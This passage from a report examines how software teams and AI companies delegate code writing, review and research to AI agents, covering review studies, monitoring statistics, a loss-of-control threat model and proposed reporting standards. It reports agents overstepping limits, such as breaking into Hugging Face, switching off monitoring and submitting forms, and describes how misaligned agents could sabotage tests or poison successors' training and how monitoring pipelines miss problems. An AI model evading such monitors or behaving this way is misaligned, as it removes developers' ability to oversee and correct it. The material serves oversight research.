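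Some of the later methods could still help. The operator's practice of asking several models the same question resembles running one program through several compilers. In both cases, a disagreement shows that something needs attention. Agreement between AI models is less reassuring than agreement between compilers, because the models may all misread the question.

### The argument for ending human code review

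Monperrus (2026) argues in *The End of Code Review* that checking software no longer requires human review. Software teams say they review code to find faults, enforce a consistent style, spread knowledge and keep everyone aware of how the code is changing. Monperrus argues that agents can now serve all these purposes at lower cost. On this view, agents can examine every change without getting tired, read a file's full history, run the tests and write explanations for anyone who needs them.

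Monperrus calls the usual compromise, in which agents write code and people must review it, a "dead end". People approve agents' code because it looks right and the tests pass, so their approval provides little assurance. They also can't keep up with the volume. At the company that doubled its output, silent approvals multiplied and AI came to review most changes, which fits both points. Developers at large organisations spend 10 to 15% of their working hours on review, according to a study the paper cites. That time stays the same while the benefit of their review shrinks as AI reviewers improve.

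Monperrus would have people approve high-risk changes, new designs and regulated code, where a named person must answer for the decision. Agents would approve most other changes. The healthcare operator instead approved every release herself, but she had already stopped having people read the code.

The paper presents no new data, and its argument about the aims of review is incomplete. It lists team awareness as an aim but does not separately explain how agents would serve it. As for knowledge, it shows that agents can produce explanations, but not that people learn from them. The students who built a game with an agent finished with better code but understood it less. Monperrus accepts that teams may lose informal conversations about the code and suggests replacing them with pair programming and mentoring.

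In *Code Review Agent Benchmark*, Zhang, Ruan and colleagues (2026) measured how well AI review tools find faults. They turned problems that human reviewers had raised in real pull requests into tests, gave the same pull requests to four AI tools, and had another agent revise the code according to each tool's comments. Together, the four tools led to fixes for only about 40% of the problems. Newer tools may do better, and the comparison favours people because it includes only problems that a person found. The AI tools often commented on other aspects of the code, which is a reason to use both human and AI reviewers.

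AI review doesn't necessarily relieve people either. Tunc (2026), in *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?*, used the 2025 introduction of GitHub's AI reviewer to study its effect on public projects. Reviews of human contributions became faster, but people and bots submitted more code, and the bots' pull requests took longer to review. Overall, the burden on maintainers increased. Monperrus, who wants to end human code review, could reply that the maintainers were still reviewing the extra code themselves.

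### Do AI reviewers share blind spots?

In the healthcare case, the agents that wrote and reviewed the code all used Anthropic's Claude models. Ferris and Bonilla note that these agents may have shared blind spots. Monperrus also acknowledges this risk, and proposes that several independent reviewers, possibly based on different models, must all agree before a change goes ahead.

In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested pairs of models on 116 programming problems. One model wrote a solution, then the same model or another reviewed it without running the code and submitted a final version.

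| Writer | Reviewer | Correct before review | Correct after review | Fixed | Broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 83 | 98 | 21 | 6 |
| GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 83 | 104 | 26 | 5 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 106 | 106 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | 106 | 96 | 3 | 13 |

GPT-5.5 fixed 21 of its own 33 failures, so a model can find many of its own mistakes on a second reading. A different model isn't always a better reviewer. GPT-5.5 fixed no more of Claude's ten failures than Claude did, and it broke many more correct solutions, partly because the reviewer had to submit a program and couldn't simply approve or object. The problems were also short and fully specified, and newer models have since come out.

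On real pull requests, mixing models seems to help somewhat. In December 2026, GitHub introduced a setting that sends one change to eight AI reviewers and combines their findings (Pogorelec, 2026, *GitHub Copilot brings multiple AI reviewers to the same code change*). According to 송 (2026), in *깃허브 코파일럿, AI 리뷰어 여럿이 코드 검토…모델 섞자 치명적 버그 66.2% 잡았다*, mixing models raised the share of critical bugs caught from 61.3% to 66.2% at a budget of $3. That gain is about one in eight of the critical bugs the reviewers would otherwise have missed, and about a third of all critical bugs still got through.

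Requiring all reviewers to agree also holds up some correct changes, because AI reviewers sometimes object to correct code. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) found that more detailed instructions can make this worse. If each of four reviewers wrongly objected to 10% of correct changes, independently of the others, about 34% of correct changes (1 − 0.9⁴) would meet at least one objection. People would then have to settle these objections, which is work the AI reviewers were supposed to spare them.

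### Requirements that nobody wrote down

A reviewer can check code only against what it knows about the code's purpose. In *The Specification as Quality Gate*, Zietsman (2026) planted faults in small functions and asked AI models to review them. Claude found all five textbook programming errors in every run. Four AI tools then reviewed functions that broke specialised rules, five times each, without a description of those rules.

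One function checked diagnosis codes for medical records. In the American coding system, a code for the cause of an injury can't be the main diagnosis, so if a patient breaks a wrist in a fall, the fall can't be the main diagnosis. The function broke this rule, and none of the four tools caught the error in a total of 20 reviews. Another function swapped the minimum fuel reserves for jets and piston aircraft. Claude confidently defended the wrong figures in all five runs, while Google's Gemini caught the swap every time. Requiring unanimous approval would have stopped the fuel error but not the diagnosis code error, and requiring only a majority would have let both through.

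The experiment used a handful of invented functions, with faults Zietsman chose to test this idea, so it shows that such blind spots exist but not how common they are. In an earlier version, comments in the code stated the rules, so the AI only had to compare the code with the comments. Zietsman removed them to make the test fair, but the earlier version suggests a remedy, since writing a rule down can make an otherwise invisible fault easy to find. On the reset page, a test that compares response times for registered and unregistered addresses would catch the removal of the half-second wait, but somebody has to know that the rule exists before they can write the test.

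Monperrus would leave people the changes that depend on requirements no agent has seen. *Agents Supersede the Reviewer, Not the Review*, a reply by a developer who runs a similar system of AI reviewers, disagrees about how many changes that covers. It accepts that agents are better at looking for faults line by line, but argues that for every significant change, a person must decide what "correct" means and answer for the result. In its main example, an AI reviewer found factual errors in two blog posts and a person decided how to correct them. This is weak evidence about software, where agents often correct faults themselves.

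The reply is more convincing on a practical point. A system that sends only uncertain cases to people works only if the agents recognise when they are uncertain, and Claude wasn't uncertain about the fuel reserves. A team could measure how often such faults get through by having people examine a random sample of the changes the agents approved and count the faults caused by a missing requirement. If there were very few, Monperrus would be right about most of that team's changes.

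### When a system vouches for its own actions

Even a reviewer that knows the requirements needs evidence of what the agent did. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) describes a "reduced-supervision paradox". An agent is useful because nobody has to watch each step, but the less people watch, the more they depend on the software around the agent to record its actions, stop it and check the result. The same system may then carry out an action and produce the explanation and test results used to justify it.

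They examined 63 public papers, manuals and other documents about agents. Of these, 40 clearly described the tools an agent could use, and 37 described records of its actions. Only six clearly showed where someone could stop the agent before a consequential step, and only four showed that something independent of the agent checked its work. Two described a way to repair the effects of a mistake. One researcher did most of the classification, and the documents weren't a representative sample. A system may also have safeguards that its documents don't mention, so the counts reflect only what outsiders can verify about the products' safety.

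Shi and DiFranzo don't automatically count a second call to the same model as an independent check. A human reviewer isn't fully independent either if they see only the agent's summary. Independence depends on whether the checker has different evidence and the power to stop the action. By this standard, the healthcare operator's second agent was only partly independent, because it hadn't seen the first agent's conversation but belonged to the same family of models. When she tried a page on the staging site, she had evidence that didn't depend on any agent's account. She had no such evidence for the backups, and another AI reviewer reading the same "backup finished" message would have made the same mistake.

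### How common self-review is

In a November 2026 survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe, 47% said their organisations rely on coding agents to review the code those agents wrote (Kerner, 2026, *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*). LeadDev, a publisher for engineering leaders, ran the survey, and CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, sponsored it.

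People usually still review the code as well. In the same survey, 82% said developers manually review most or all AI-written code before it joins the project. If both figures describe the same respondents, at least 29% work in organisations that do both. But 58% said they understand what a change is for without understanding every detail, and another 11% mostly check that the code runs and passes its tests. Only 18% said reviewers regularly have enough context to judge how a change affects the wider system.

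Most respondents (74%) said a person always or usually verifies the problems an AI reviewer reports. This catches false alarms but not the problems the AI missed. To find those, an organisation would need to record the faults that reach customers, and only 22% said theirs does. CodeRabbit has an interest in showing that human review is overloaded, though the finding that most developers still review code by hand does little to support that claim.

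CodeRabbit's chief executive told Kerner that most of the company's low-risk changes go out without human review. The company tracks the faults each engineer introduces, and an engineer who releases risky changes without asking for a review needs human review until their record improves. This is close to Monperrus's proposal, with a way to restore human checking when results get worse, but it works only for faults that somebody eventually notices.

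LeadDev also asked who is accountable when one agent writes a change, another reviews it and an automated system adds it to the project. Of the respondents, 48% named the person who requested the change and 14% named the person who approved it. The person who asked for a faster reset page could therefore be blamed for a security hole that neither agent reported, much like the operators in Elish's moral crumple zones.

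## AI companies that delegate their own research and code

At Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, coding agents help to build the next AI model by writing its training code, filtering its training text and running some of its safety tests. A fault in this work could end up in a more capable AI system, which might then help to build another. The harm could therefore spread further than that from a faulty password-reset page, which affects one company's customers.

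AI companies use the term "recursive self-improvement" for AI systems designing and developing their own successors. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), writes that "we must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight". Kaplan cites uncertainties about alignment, which means getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend.

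Pistillo and colleagues at Apollo Research call the companies' step-by-step delegation "Handoff". Their November 2026 report divides it into the work itself, the review of that work, and decisions. Handoff would be complete once no person directs, carries out, reviews or authorises the development of new models. According to the report, companies expect this in 2027 or 2028. Apollo has a commercial interest in the subject because it makes a monitoring tool for coding agents, described in its *Reducing the risk*, but most of the report's figures come from the AI companies.

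### How much of the work agents do

In November 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude had written more than 90% of the code merged into its codebase. The Decoder reports that this share was in the low single digits before Claude Code came out in February 2025, and that Anthropic's engineers shipped eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. About 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at Anthropic at any one time in August. OpenAI's research organisation used 5.7 workdays of agent effort for every workday of human labour.

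Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* grades research work on a six-level scale, from no AI involvement to full autonomy. This gives a better idea of how much people directed the work than Claude's share of the code does. At the level "AI collaborates", agents do large pieces of a task under close human direction. At the next level, "AI leads", agents complete most of a task from a general request, while people supervise, correct and approve the results. More than 90% of Anthropic's work was at "AI collaborates" or above. The share at "AI leads" rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. None of the work Anthropic measured was fully autonomous.

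The 26% figure shows that within six months, people moved from directing each step to approving results in a quarter of the work. Approving results was the stage at which people missed most silent defects in the earlier experiment. Pistillo and colleagues take the rise to mean that safety assessments and decisions to release models are increasingly passing to agents. The figure doesn't support that, because people still approve the results when AI "leads". Elsewhere in their report, they call decisions the least advanced part of Handoff.

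OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by September the company had what it calls an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its agents were also handling more complex tasks than before and succeeding at them more often.

An agent that can do single tasks may still be unable to finish a whole project. Suppose, for illustration, that agents complete half of their tasks without help. If a project consisted of five such tasks in a row, each with an independent chance of success, they would finish it unaided about 3% of the time (0.5⁵). They could do better by retrying after a failure, but somebody has to notice the failure first, and people may check less carefully as the success rate rises.

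### The share of agents' activity that people read

Both companies use AI monitors to look through transcripts of agents' sessions, which record what an agent wrote and did. Anthropic's monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week as potentially harmful. Other software then filters and summarises the flagged ones, and people read about 50. The number of flags comes from Anthropic's page of measurements, and the number read comes from its *Risk Report* (August 2026).

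Anthropic doesn't give the total number of transcripts, but it does report that monitors flag one or two in every thousand. Pistillo and colleagues use this to work out the total and the share that people read:

- If monitors flag one in 1,000, there are 100,000 × 1,000 = 100 million transcripts a week, and people read 50 ÷ 100 million = 0.00005% of them.
- If monitors flag two in 1,000, there are 50 million transcripts, and people read 0.0001%.

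At Anthropic, people read one transcript in every one or two million, and one in 2,000 of those that monitors flagged. The comparable share at OpenAI was between one in 100,000 and one in 10,000, though the two companies may not count sessions in the same way. Anthropic's figures cover only its most-used internal platform and leave out ordinary supervision, such as a researcher reading the results of their own agent or a colleague reviewing a pull request.

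### Why that share isn't the chance of missing a problem

If people chose 50 transcripts at random from 100 million, they would have a one in two million chance of picking any particular one. But they read transcripts that monitors and filters have selected. The chance of catching a serious problem this way is

chance that a monitor flags it × chance that the filters pass it on × chance that the reader recognises it.

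In each row of this table, people read 50 transcripts a week. The percentages are invented.

| Situation | Monitor flags it | Filters pass it on | Reader recognises it | Chance of catching it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every stage works fairly well | 90% | 80% | 90% | 65% |
| The filters discard most real problems | 90% | 5% | 90% | 4% |
| The agent has switched off monitoring | 0% | – | – | 0% |

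A team that reads a tiny share of its transcripts may have a good chance of catching a problem or none at all, depending on which transcripts it reads. If the team skimmed 5,000 random transcripts instead of reading 50 selected ones, it would have only a one in 20,000 chance of seeing a particular problem, even if skimming were as reliable as careful reading. Reading the selected transcripts gives a far better chance, provided the monitors work reasonably well.

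Companies have tested their monitors, but the later stages are largely unmeasured. Pistillo and colleagues quote Anthropic as saying it "did not run extensive evaluations" of the summaries and the human review, and note that OpenAI lists reliability standards for human reviewers as future work. The scenario in the last row of the table is also plausible. Anthropic has acknowledged that there are simple ways to disable its monitoring, and OpenAI's agents have started sessions with monitoring switched off.

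In 2026, Anthropic searched for evaluations in which its models had reached real systems over the internet. The search shows both the value and the limits of selecting which transcripts to review. At first it missed a set of transcripts that contained an incident from January. Anthropic discovered them only in August, while collecting material for METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A simple scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude reviewed those, finding all four known incidents again. No team of people could have read that many transcripts, but the January incident had gone unnoticed for about seven months because nobody had searched the transcripts that contained it.

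People can verify some delegated work with very little reading. About 10,000 OpenAI agents produced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluid flow, in 88 hours. Pistillo and colleagues estimate that one person would need roughly 3,500 to 4,500 years of full-time work to read everything the agents wrote. But a computer checked the proof, so nobody had to read the agents' notes to know the result was correct. Most AI research has no such check; for example, no program can prove that a safety test measured the right thing.

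### Decisions that people still make

Pistillo and colleagues separate two kinds of decision. The first is setting direction, which means choosing which questions to study and which experiments to run. The second is authorisation, which means approving steps that would have severe or hard-to-reverse consequences if they were wrong, such as starting an expensive training run, releasing a model or weakening the oversight of agents.

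Agents have begun to take over some research decisions. In one Anthropic project, agents designed every experiment, and people's only meaningful role was to set the overall direction. People still make the broader decisions. OpenAI states that people set research priorities, judge which results to pursue, and decide whether to "scale, pause, or deploy systems".

The clearest objection to the idea that AI companies are losing control of their research is that they can refuse to release a model, which can stop many faults from reaching the public. However, refusing release doesn't prevent harm the model causes while the company is using it internally. People also need good information to know when to refuse, and some of it now comes from AI agents, which generate test material for new models, then summarise and analyse the results. If an agent's summary leaves out a worrying result, the executive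 who approves the release has what Aghion and Tirole described as formal authority, but little real authority.

Pistillo and colleagues mention a trial in which people's AI agents had secret instructions to favour one option, and people chose that option 86% of the time. How worrying that is depends on how often they would have chosen it anyway and whether a better option was available. Pistillo and colleagues also expect oversight to get harder as agents' tasks become more abstract. A reviewer can test whether a program runs faster, but it is harder to tell whether an agent dropped a line of safety research because it was unpromising or for some other reason.

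### How delegation could lead to severe loss of control

In the worst case, a company unknowingly relies on misaligned agents, meaning agents that pursue goals their developers didn't intend. These agents have much of the access employees have, and human review is too weak to catch what they do. They pass their misalignment on to the next model, while competition pushes the company to remove the people who might have noticed the problem. Apollo Research's *A Loss of Control Threat Map for AI Research and Development* (2026) treats automated AI research as one of the leading routes to loss of control. Anthropic also calls it a priority threat and says its likelihood depends on whether AI systems have dangerous goals and how well people monitor them.

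There is good evidence that agents sometimes do things their developers didn't want. According to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026, and tests of finished models could not have caught this. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes milder cases, such as Claude submitting a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have. Anthropic reports that these cases had minimal real-world impact.

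The argument for catastrophe is mainly about agents with lasting, hidden goals, and an agent that oversteps a limit to finish its task doesn't necessarily have one. In its August *Risk Report*, Anthropic judged it "very unlikely" that its models had severe, pervasive misalignment of this kind that it didn't know about. But the company also acknowledged that models may recognise tests more often than it believes, and a model that knows it is being tested can behave well for that reason. Standard tests also failed to distinguish ordinary models from "Hacker-Opus", a model that Anthropic researchers had deliberately trained to be misaligned. Good test results are therefore weaker evidence than they look, which leaves hidden misalignment a real possibility without showing that it is likely.

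Agents inside AI companies have access to the training process. They write training code, filter data and help supply the reward signal, the score that tells a model during training which of its answers are good. METR concluded in May 2026 that these agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small "rogue deployments". A company can respond by limiting access, as with the healthcare platform whose agents couldn't reach real patient data. Anthropic's *Risk Report* lists closed-off test environments, pull request reviews and automatic blocking among its safeguards. Such limits hinder an agent that only makes code run faster less than one that designs and trains new models, because the second needs access to the training process.

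### Would a fault pass to the next model?

A misaligned agent could influence its successor by tampering with the training data or the reward signal. It could also sabotage the tests, so that people unknowingly use a bad model. *Handoff* calls this a "misalignment cycle", in which each generation inherits the fault and is more capable than the last. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* warns that AI systems could sabotage alignment experiments or poison the training of future systems.

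The danger of the cycle would depend heavily on review. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each new model has a 2% chance of becoming seriously misaligned on its own, and that a misaligned model always passes the misalignment on to the next model unless the company catches and removes it.

| Share of inherited faults the company catches | Chance that the tenth model is misaligned |
|---|---|
| All | 2% |
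| Half | 4% |
| One in ten | 12% |
| None | 18% |

If review catches half of the inherited faults, the risk stays close to its original level. With little or no review, the risk grows with each generation. These calculations leave out the increase in capability, so they may understate the danger. The tenth model could do far more harm than the first and might hide its faults better. The calculations may also overstate the danger, because tampering with something as large as a model's training could easily fail. Pistillo and colleagues present the cycle as an illustration and give no case of a real agent passing on its misalignment this way.

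Agents could also make their successors safer. OpenAI hopes that automated research will help solve alignment, and an honest agent could check far more training data for tampering than people can. *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks*, however, predicts that automation will speed up capabilities research much more than alignment research. One reason to expect this is that capabilities are easier to measure. A company can quickly see whether a change made its model better at programming, but it may not find out for a long time whether the change made the model more honest.

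### The pressure to remove people

As agents speed up the rest of a project, the time people spend on it becomes a larger share of the total, and cutting that time makes a bigger difference. Suppose a research project takes 90 days of work and 10 days of human review. Cutting the review to one day would shorten the project from 100 days to 91. If agents did the 90 days of work in nine, the same cut would shorten the project from 19 days to 10, nearly doubling the company's speed. Computer scientists call this general rule Amdahl's law.

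At Anthropic, Claude sessions spend about 80% of their time waiting for human input. A company that keeps careful reviewers may therefore fall behind one that doesn't. *Handoff* argues that falling behind matters most when companies expect an early lead to become permanent.

Companies under pressure to remove people may still need them. At Google, AI's share of new code has risen from 25% in October 2024 to 75%, but human developers still review that code, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI*. How much control this review gives them depends on how closely they read the code.

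METR's findings at Anthropic are similar. According to Globaia's summary, Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice its earlier rate, mainly because AI was helping researchers. Agents working alone could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training. If people still do work that agents can't, removing them would slow the company down. This protects human control only while the agents' limitations last, and OpenAI's report of growing success on harder tasks suggests that these limitations are shrinking.

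Companies can also choose to go slower. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) notes that OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing part of their training to improve safety after the incidents of 2026. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* states that recursive self-improvement is "not inevitable". It is hard for one company to keep going slower if its competitors don't, but these decisions show that competition doesn't determine everything companies do.

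The evidence is strongest for AI agents' access, the growing delegation and the pressure for speed, and weakest for hidden misalignment that survives from one model to the next. Even if all of this happened, the loss of control might be bounded rather than permanent, meaning that people could still contain it with great difficulty. It is unknown whether human review would catch this misalignment, but a company could measure that now.

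### Apollo's proposed reporting standard

Pistillo and colleagues want a US government centre for AI standards to set up a task force that decides what AI companies must report about Handoff. Companies would report to the government, the public, or both, and outsiders would check the reports. The proposal includes seven measures.

| Subject | What the company would report | What could stay hidden |
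|---|---|---|
| Detection | The share of deliberately planted faults that get past both monitors and people | Kinds of fault that nobody thought to plant |
| Speed of response | The time from an agent's action to a flag, from the flag to human review, and from review to repair | Problems that no monitor flagged |
| Autonomy | The automation level of each type of research task | Whether the people who approve the work understand it |
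| Resources | The computing power and other access that agents can use without approval | Access that agents gain by getting round a limit |
| Reserved decisions | A list of decisions that only people may make | Whether people make them independently |
| Human judgement | The share of planted bad proposals that people reject | How people respond when an agent is trying to mislead them |
| Breaches | Every case in which an agent made a reserved decision | Breaches that nobody noticed |

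The detection measure would be the most useful, because it tests the whole chain of monitors, filters and readers instead of counting transcripts. An AI company could plant a code change with a hidden security hole and see whether anyone stops it. Other industries already run similar tests. The US airport security agency projects fake weapons onto the X-ray images that its screeners watch, and medical laboratories have to process samples whose results the evaluators already know.

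Even a perfect score would leave some doubt. If a company planted 100 faults and found them all, its true miss rate could still be about 3%, since at that rate it would find all 100 about one time in 20. Pistillo and colleagues add that people and AI models behave differently when they suspect a test, so the results probably overstate how well they do in ordinary work. A misaligned agent might also hide a fault more cleverly than the people who design the test do.

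One incident at OpenAI shows why response time should be measured on its own. A monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the run didn't end until two and a half hours after that. A sudden increase in flags could make such delays much longer. If an incident produced 5,000 transcripts that people had to read, a team reading 50 a week would need 100 weeks, though a company would presumably assign more people in an emergency.

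Reporting autonomy by type of task would also show whether AI-led work is concentrated in a few lines of research, which the 26% figure does not. Suppose a company has 20 lines of research. AI might lead a quarter of the tasks in each, or every task in five of them and none in the other 15. The overall share is about 25% either way, but in the second case people only supervise and approve the work in five lines of research. *Handoff* therefore proposes flagging every line of research in which AI leads all the tasks. Comprehension audits could then test whether the people approving that work understand it.

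The list of reserved decisions would make it harder for a company to give up those decisions gradually, because the company would have to change the list. Anthropic is considering requiring "human review and approval of certain decisions", but hasn't said which. A list can't guarantee that people think for themselves, so the proposal also includes tests of whether they reject bad proposals.

Companies have reasons to keep much of this secret. METR could freely share the main conclusions of its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could help other AI developers. Confidential reports to the government would partly avoid this problem, but outside scientists couldn't check the government's reading of them. Cotra argues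 that companies' safety claims are still too imprecise to verify, and that evaluators should publish as much of the underlying evidence as possible so that others can judge it.

Outside evaluators also need enough access to notice what a company leaves out. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends giving them access similar to employees', with detailed public reports at least every three months. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that such arrangements may achieve little if the findings don't influence the company's decisions. Pistillo and colleagues call METR's assessment of Anthropic the most extensive independent one so far, but a planned check of how much computing power the company devoted to safety was dropped partway through.

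## Practices proposed to keep people in control

Apollo Research's proposed reporting standard would measure how well AI companies oversee their agents, but the people who review the agents' work would still need help. A developer checking an agent's work can't read everything, gets tired, and may know the code less well each month. Most of the proposed practices are ways to select more carefully what the developer sees or to keep the developer able to judge it.

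### An agent that learns when to ask

An agent with fixed permission settings tends to ask too often about harmless actions and too rarely about dangerous ones. In *Hedwig*, Shukla, Feng and Wang (2026) describe a prototype coding agent that adjusts its autonomy based on its user's past reactions. They first surveyed 21 users of coding agents, 20 of whom had programmed for at least eight years. Thirteen worried about subtle bugs that pass review, and 12 worried about losing their understanding of the code. Eleven wanted the agent to check in at important milestones, and two others wanted it to check in only when something risky or unexpected came up.

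A Hedwig user can write rules in ordinary language. Hedwig classifies each rule as a hard constraint, which software outside the AI model enforces, or as guidance, which the model reads but may not follow. In the paper's example, "never write to files under config/prod/" becomes a hard constraint, while a request to reuse existing code becomes guidance. The user sees and confirms this classification. This step would have helped the five people in Yan's incidents who mistook a written instruction for an enforced rule.

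If no hard constraint settles the matter, a small statistical model gives the proposed action a score between 0 and 1:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*)).

Here e is about 2.72, and *z* is a weighted sum of 13 facts about the action. These include the size of the change, how much other code it could affect, whether it touches security, how often the user has refused similar actions, and how confident the AI model is. After each approval or refusal, Hedwig adjusts the weights a little. In the paper's example, an action that scores above 0.90 goes ahead and appears only in the summary at the end. An action that scores between 0.20 and 0.90 also goes ahead, but Hedwig flags it for the user to inspect later. If the score is below 0.20, Hedwig stops and asks the user.

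The table applies these limits to the reset page, with invented values of *z*.

| Change | *z* | Score | What Hedwig does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct a spelling mistake in the reset email | 3 | 0.95 | Makes the change |
| Remove the half-second wait | 1 | 0.73 | Makes the change and flags it |
| Change how the server checks a reset key | −2 | 0.12 | Asks first |

The spelling correction is routine because it is tiny, no other code depends on it, and the user has approved many like it. The change to the key check is risky because a mistake could let a stranger into an account. But if the user approves several such changes and *z* rises to −1, the score becomes 0.27, and Hedwig makes the next one without asking. A user who always wants to see these changes should write a hard constraint.

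Flagging a change for later review works when someone can still undo the change. A developer can restore the half-second wait before the release, but can't take back a sent email. Hedwig doesn't yet account for whether an action is reversible, which Shukla and colleagues list as a limitation.

### How well Hedwig chose its questions

Shukla and colleagues tested Hedwig on two small tasks with 11 file changes in total. In place of real users, they invented a cautious developer and a permissive one, and trained Hedwig on 20 made-up decisions by each, repeated three times. For comparison, they gave Claude Code the same preferences in a written instruction file. Another AI model judged which of the 11 changes each developer would have wanted to approve beforehand.

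| Agent | Developer | Questions asked | Needed questions it asked | Unneeded questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedwig | Cautious | 6 | 4 of 4 | 2 |
| Claude Code | Cautious | 2 | 2 of 4 | 0 |
| Hedwig | Permissive | 4 | None needed | 4 |
| Claude Code | Permissive | 0 | None needed | 0 |

For the cautious developer, Claude Code changed the inputs of two functions without asking, despite instructions to ask. Hedwig asked about both. But it also caused extra interruptions, especially for the permissive developer, who wanted none.

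This is weak evidence that Hedwig is safer. Each agent did the tasks only once, so the result depends on two questions. Unlike Claude Code, Hedwig had training decisions to learn from. Shukla and colleagues also excluded Claude Code's ordinary permission prompts, because these appear whatever the user prefers. Both tasks were routine, so the test can't show how Hedwig would handle login code or a customer data migration, where a missed question would matter most.

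A more basic problem is that Hedwig infers that a user wants fewer check-ins if they approve at least 90% of actions. Claude Code's users approved 97% of permission prompts, so a typical user would reach that threshold whether or not they read the prompts. Hedwig also records how carefully people review, which could help it distinguish trust from fatigue, but neither of the invented developers got tired, so they did not test this.

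The AI model's confidence also came to count more towards approval for the cautious developer, the permissive one and a third with mixed habits. A model that is confidently wrong, as Claude was about the fuel reserves in Zietsman's experiment, would therefore gain freedom. By the paper's definitions, the riskiness of a change came to count more in favour of approval for the cautious developer and less for the permissive one, which looks backwards. However, Hedwig lets users inspect these weights and withdraw its freedom on one subject without resetting everything else, so an attentive user could notice and correct such a shift.

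### Matching review to risk

A team can apply the same idea to finished pull requests by checking routine changes quickly and having people read the dangerous ones closely. This addresses the problem at the company that doubled its output, where each reviewer had about twice as many pull requests. Tomašev and colleagues suggest judging a task by how bad a failure would be, whether anyone could undo it, and how easily someone can verify the result. For the reset page, a team might decide as follows.

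| Change | Possible harm | Can the team undo it? | Review |
|---|---|---|---|
| New button colour | The page looks odd | Yes, in minutes | Automated tests and an AI reviewer |
| Removal of the half-second wait | Strangers find out who is a customer | The code, but not the leak | Close reading by someone who knows the log-in system |
| Wider access to the server that stores backups | A thief copies every record | No | Close reading, and approval by a second person |
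| Deletion of old reset keys from the live database | The command also deletes customers | Only from a working backup | A trial on a copy, then approval by a person |

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 changes contain ten serious faults, and that eight of these are in the 50 changes that touch log-in code, infrastructure or customer data. A close reading takes 30 minutes per change and catches 80% of the faults. Reading the 50 risky changes would take 25 hours and catch about six of the ten faults, while reading 50 changes chosen at random would take just as long and catch fewer than one on average. Reading all 1,000 would catch eight but take 500 hours.

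The gain depends on sorting the changes correctly. A rule that sends every change in the log-in folder to a person would catch the removal of the wait but miss a change to a shared time setting, stored elsewhere, that also keeps customers logged in for a day. Reading a random sample of the "routine" changes would show how often the rule misses such changes, but would use up some of the time saved.

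An agent that makes a dangerous change without understanding the danger may also label the change routine, so it matters who does the sorting. Jha, Anand and colleagues (2026), in *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy*, reviewed 142 studies of security in AI-assisted programming and found that most defences rely on an AI model's judgement. Sorting changes by the files and systems they touch is less precise, but a persuasive explanation can't influence it.

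Jha and colleagues describe six levels of autonomy, from completing a line of code to starting tasks unprompted, and the same agent can work at several of them. At one level, a person approves each set of edits before the agent applies it. At a higher level, the person sees only the finished result. A team could therefore let an agent change button colours and look only at the result, but still approve each set of its edits to log-in code. Tomašev and colleagues note that, for the most dangerous work, closely monitoring an agent may take more resources than giving the job to a person. If a reviewer needs an hour to check an agent's change to the log-in code, a developer who knows that code might write the change in less time.

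Tomašev and colleagues propose this approach but do not test it. Some companies, including the one that doubled its output, already approve some pull requests automatically.

### Amazon's disputed sign-off rule

In March 2026, the press reported that junior and mid-level engineers at Amazon would need a senior engineer's sign-off for AI-assisted changes. The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* cites an internal email and a briefing that the Financial Times had seen. The briefing linked a "trend of incidents" to AI-assisted changes, among other things. The reports came after an outage of Amazon's shopping site had left customers unable to check out, see prices or open their accounts (Fortune, 2026).

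Amazon calls the reports of new approval requirements false. It says that only one of the incidents involved AI tools and that none involved AI-written code. In that incident, according to Amazon, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had drawn from an outdated internal page, and Amazon's own systems let the mistake spread further than it should have. However, Fortune (2026) reported that the Financial Times had seen two versions of the document for the meeting about the outages, and that a reference to AI-assisted changes had been deleted from the later one. The two accounts of the rule could both be true if the email described a plan that never took effect. There is good evidence that a senior manager proposed the sign-off, but not that Amazon ever required it.

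Requiring senior engineers to review junior engineers' AI-assisted changes would help because a junior engineer may not know enough to question an agent's code. But the rule selects changes by author and tool rather than by risk, and once agents write most of the code, it covers nearly every change junior engineers make. Suppose eight junior engineers each make ten AI-assisted changes a week, and two senior engineers split the reviews, spending 15 minutes on each change. Each senior engineer would spend ten hours a week on review, or 20 if output doubled. If they instead spent 30 minutes on each of the riskiest tenth of the original 80 changes, each would spend two hours a week.

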